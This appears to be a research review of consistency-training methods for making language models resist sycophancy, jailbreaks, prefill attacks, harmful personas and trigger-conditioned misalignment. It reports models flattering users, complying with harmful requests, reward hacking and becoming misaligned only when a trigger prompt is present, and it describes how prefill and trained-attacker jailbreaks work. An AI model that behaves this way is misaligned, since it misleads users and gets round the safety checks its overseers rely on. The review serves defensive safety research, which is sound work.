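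They also argue that a model should learn from its own current answers, since answers from older models can degrade it. The sycophancy results support this, as training Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo lowered its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. The jailbreak results are less clear. After training on refusals written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an attack success rate (ASR) of 11.2% on ClearHarm, higher than with BCT, but it still answered 87.5% of the harmless requests.

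### Matching attention and MLP states

Each transformer layer has an attention part, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds a consistency method for each. MLP consistency training penalizes the cosine distance between MLP activations on the clean and wrapped prompts, and attention consistency training penalizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between attention patterns. Both methods take their targets from the original model.

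They compared these methods with BCT and ACT on sycophancy, jailbreaks and some new threats. In the table, the influence of a hint is the rise in how often the model picks a wrong answer because the user suggested it, relative to the original model. Lower values are better in every row.

| Threat | Original | BCT | ACT | MLP | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of a hint, five models | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
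| ClearHarm attack success rate, five models | 35% | 36% | – | 37% | 27% |
| Adoption of a harmful persona | 93% | 0% | 39% | 0% | 49% |
| Effect of a prefilled reply, Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 0% | 50% | – | 46% |
| Highly distressed replies after 20 rejections | 62% | 0% | 90% | 89% | 85% |

The ClearHarm entry for ACT is a dash because the paper lists a score in one place but says elsewhere that ACT was not tested on jailbreaks.

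BCT barely affected sycophancy or jailbreaks in Gautam and colleagues' experiments, although it had worked well on both for Irpan and colleagues. This is likely because the training was weaker. Irpan's group searched for a good learning rate for each method and had 830 to 1,330 jailbreak examples per model. Gautam's group trained small LoRA matrices and had only 65 to 175 usable requests per model, with up to four wrappers each. Their ranking of the methods on these two threats may therefore depend on the training budget.

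Attention matching also made one model less safe, which the averages do not show. It halved the ClearHarm ASR of Gemma-3-27B, from 49% to 24%, but raised that of Qwen3-4B from 6% to 27%. Qwen3-4B had refused almost everything before training, so its ASR had much more room to rise than to fall. The near-perfect sycophancy scores come from multiple-choice questions, so they cover less than they appear to. On a separate test in which 50% means no sycophancy, the trained models still scored 78% to 84%, compared with 90% for the original models.

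The three methods that match internal states seem to be closely related. Training with any one of them also lowered the losses of the other two, and all three shifted Gemma-3-4B's activations in similar directions, while BCT shifted them in an unrelated direction. Irpan and colleagues had already seen a sign of this difference in the same model, where BCT moved the activations on clean and wrapped prompts further apart while making the answers more alike.

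### Threats that matching activations can't address

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here is", and the model continues from there. The model computes each token's activations only from that token and earlier ones, so the activations on the prompt are the same with and without the injected words. A penalty on the difference between them is therefore always zero and provides no training signal.

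Against this attack, Gautam and colleagues applied output matching after the injected words, using a version of BCT with an explicit KL penalty. At every position of the injected text, the penalty pulls the model's prediction toward the original model's distribution for the first token of its reply. If the model would normally begin with "I", as in "I cannot", it learns to make "I" likely even after "Sure, here is". The rise in compliance caused by the attack fell from 52 percentage points to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and from 36 to zero in Gemma-3-27B. The training loss also included ordinary examples of refusals, though with a low weight, so the penalty may not account for the whole reduction.

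When a user rejects every answer for 20 turns, Gemma-3-27B increasingly produces text that resembles emotional distress. The clean prompt contains only the original question, so the three internal methods have no clean counterpart to match for most of the conversation. All three left the model worse than before on everyday prompts. BCT needs only a calm target answer, and it eliminated the highly distressed replies.

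This training had side effects. In one test, the researchers gave the model biographical facts about a harmful figure, which can lead it to speak as that person. Training against distress raised the average alignment score from 52.6 to 62.5 out of 100 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when the facts came after. The effect on jailbreaks is unclear because the paper describes the same change on ClearHarm, from 0.49 to 0.87, as a rise in attack success in one place and a rise in refusals in another.

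BCT trained directly against such personas did much better. After training with facts about Hitler as the only wrapper, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model no longer adopted any of 44 personas, 43 of which were new to it. MLP matching also prevented adoption, but it lowered the average alignment score for harmless figures such as Einstein from 90 to 60. The four test questions were among the 19 used in training, so BCT's perfect scores are evidence that it generalizes to new personas, but not to new questions.

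### Training on the model's own replies

BCT uses fixed answers, which the original model writes before training starts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model in training write its own reply y to the wrapped prompt. A frozen copy that sees only the clean prompt then scores each token:

$$\delta_t = \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_{\text{wrapped}}) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_{\text{clean}})$$

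The sum of this over the reply, averaged over many replies, is the KL divergence from the trained model on the wrapped prompt to the original model on the clean one. BCT minimizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

The table shows how often each model chose the wrong answer that the user suggested:

| Model | Original | Fixed answers | Own replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5% | 12.9% | 8.6% |
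| Nemotron-30B | 18.8% | 12.0% | 8.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9% | 8.7% | 6.7% |
| Average | 15.4% | 11.2% | 8.1% |

Some of these are ordinary mistakes that the model also makes without a hint. Subtracting them leaves an average effect of 9.7 points for the original models, 5.5 with fixed answers and 2.4 with the model's own replies.

Han and colleagues attribute the difference to memorization. They argue that a model trained on fixed answers learns the surface form of those answers and generalizes poorly. One of their examples suggests how this happens. A question about the causes of lung cancer came with the claim that a leading expert favored saturated fat. After training on fixed answers, Qwen3-8B cited a study that pointed to the correct answer, beta-carotene supplements, but then gave the expert's answer. Because the clean prompt doesn't mention an expert, the fixed answers don't either,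 so training on them can't correct a reply that has started to take the expert's opinion into account. When the model writes its own replies during training, it produces such passages, and the frozen copy gives them a low probability.

More varied data and longer training could account for part of the on-policy method's advantage, however. It used four new replies per prompt and about 890 weight updates, while training with fixed answers used one reply per question, always the most likely one, and about 220 updates.

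To test resistance to jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained a separate attacker model against each defended model and gave it up to 40 attempts at each of 83 harmful requests. The attackers succeeded on 94% to 100% of the requests against the original models. After BCT, they succeeded on 16.9% against Qwen3-4B, 12.0% against Qwen3-8B and none against gpt-oss-20b. After on-policy training, the rates were 0%, 1.2% and 0%, respectively.

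BCT's perfect result on gpt-oss-20b means little, because the model's accuracy on math problems had fallen from 90.6% to 6.8%. BCT's training settings were harsh, with a learning rate ten times that of the on-policy runs and nine passes over the data, compared with one in Irpan and colleagues' work. On-policy training left gpt-oss-20b's math accuracy at 88.4%. But "minimal capability degradation" understates the losses in Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy fell from 80.8% to 59.2% on math and from 57.1% to 37.9% on graduate-level science questions.

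### Sealing conditional misalignment

Fixes for emergent misalignment can leave a model whose behavior depends on the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three such fixes: diluting the harmful data with benign data, fine-tuning on good examples afterward, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds a system prompt describing the bad behavior to the harmful training data, so that the model associates the behavior with that prompt. With all three fixes, models could pass standard tests and still be broadly misaligned when the prompt contained a trigger. Models trained on Kaczér and colleagues' mixtures of harmful and safe data could have the same fault, which general questions without a trigger might not reveal.

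In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, Gautam and Shah treated the inoculation prompt as the wrapper. They first fine-tuned three open models on reckless advice about extreme sports, with a system prompt stating that the model gives such advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to 28.9–40.4% of general questions when the prompt was present, but were almost never misaligned without it.

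The researchers then collected about 200 answers from each model without the prompt, and trained that model for one epoch to give the same answers with the prompt restored. Misalignment fell by between 96% and 100%. The same amount of training on ordinary instructions had a much smaller effect, so training the models to match their own answers seems to matter. Paraphrases and indirect versions of the prompt produced misaligned answers at most 3% of the time. With the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the models still gave misaligned answers roughly 11% to 17% of the time, compared with an average of 60% for the original models.

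A commenter asked whether the models had simply learned to ignore system prompts. Gautam and Shah conceded that the models might ignore instructions to give harmful advice, and proposed testing for lost abilities in future work. Whether a model still follows system prompts matters as much to a developer as the misalignment score, because customers use them to give legitimate instructions.

### The clean answer sets the standard

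All these methods train the model to copy whatever it does on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept a harmful request only if the model refused its clean version, and they warn that training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe.

Africa and Mani applied BCT and ACT to models they had fine-tuned to misbehave in specific ways. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, fell by 48.5 percentage points with BCT and 55.2 with ACT. Emergent misalignment fell by about 17 points with each. Sycophancy rose by 10.0 points with BCT and 18.8 with ACT. The sycophantic models had learned to confirm users' arithmetic, and their answers to clean prompts were often already sycophantic. The rise with BCT is uncertain, since sycophancy fell in 7 of the 20 BCT runs.

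Refusals also weakened. On the StrongREJECT scale from 0 to 1, average compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and it increased in 489 of 494 runs. Most of these runs used other methods, in which a model trains on answers it has selected or revised itself. The new average is still low, but an increase this consistent is a good reason to repeat refusal tests after any consistency training, even if the training data is unrelated to harmful requests.

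### Does prompt consistency protect against changes to the weights?

None of these studies measured whether a model trained to be consistent across prompts is also more stable under weight noise, quantization or later fine-tuning. The persona experiments used 4-bit weights throughout, so they show that consistency training can work on a quantized model, but not whether its effect would persist if the weights were quantized after training.

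There is an indirect reason to expect some benefit. BCT on jailbreaks is a form of safety training, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary safety training made refusals considerably more stable under quantization. A simple model shows why the benefit may be limited. Suppose the score for refusing is

$$b + wc$$

where c is 1 if the prompt contains a jailbreak wrapper and 0 if it doesn't. With b = 2.2 and w = −3, the model refuses the clean request 90% of the time and the wrapped one 31% of the time. Perfect consistency training sets w to 0, so both rates are 90%. If rounding then changes w by −0.5, the score on the wrapped prompt falls by 0.5, exactly as much as it would have before training. Refusals fall only to 85%, because the model starts from a higher score, but the score is as sensitive to w as ever.

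Matching internal states could help more if it removed the wrapper's signal c before c reached w. Errors in w would then have no effect, but errors in the earlier layers that remove c could let it through again.

Fine-tuning can also change b, which affects the refusal rate for both prompts. If it lowers b from 2.2 to −2.2, the model refuses only 10% of the time with or without the wrapper. Because the two rates still match, a test of prompt consistency would not detect the drop in refusals.
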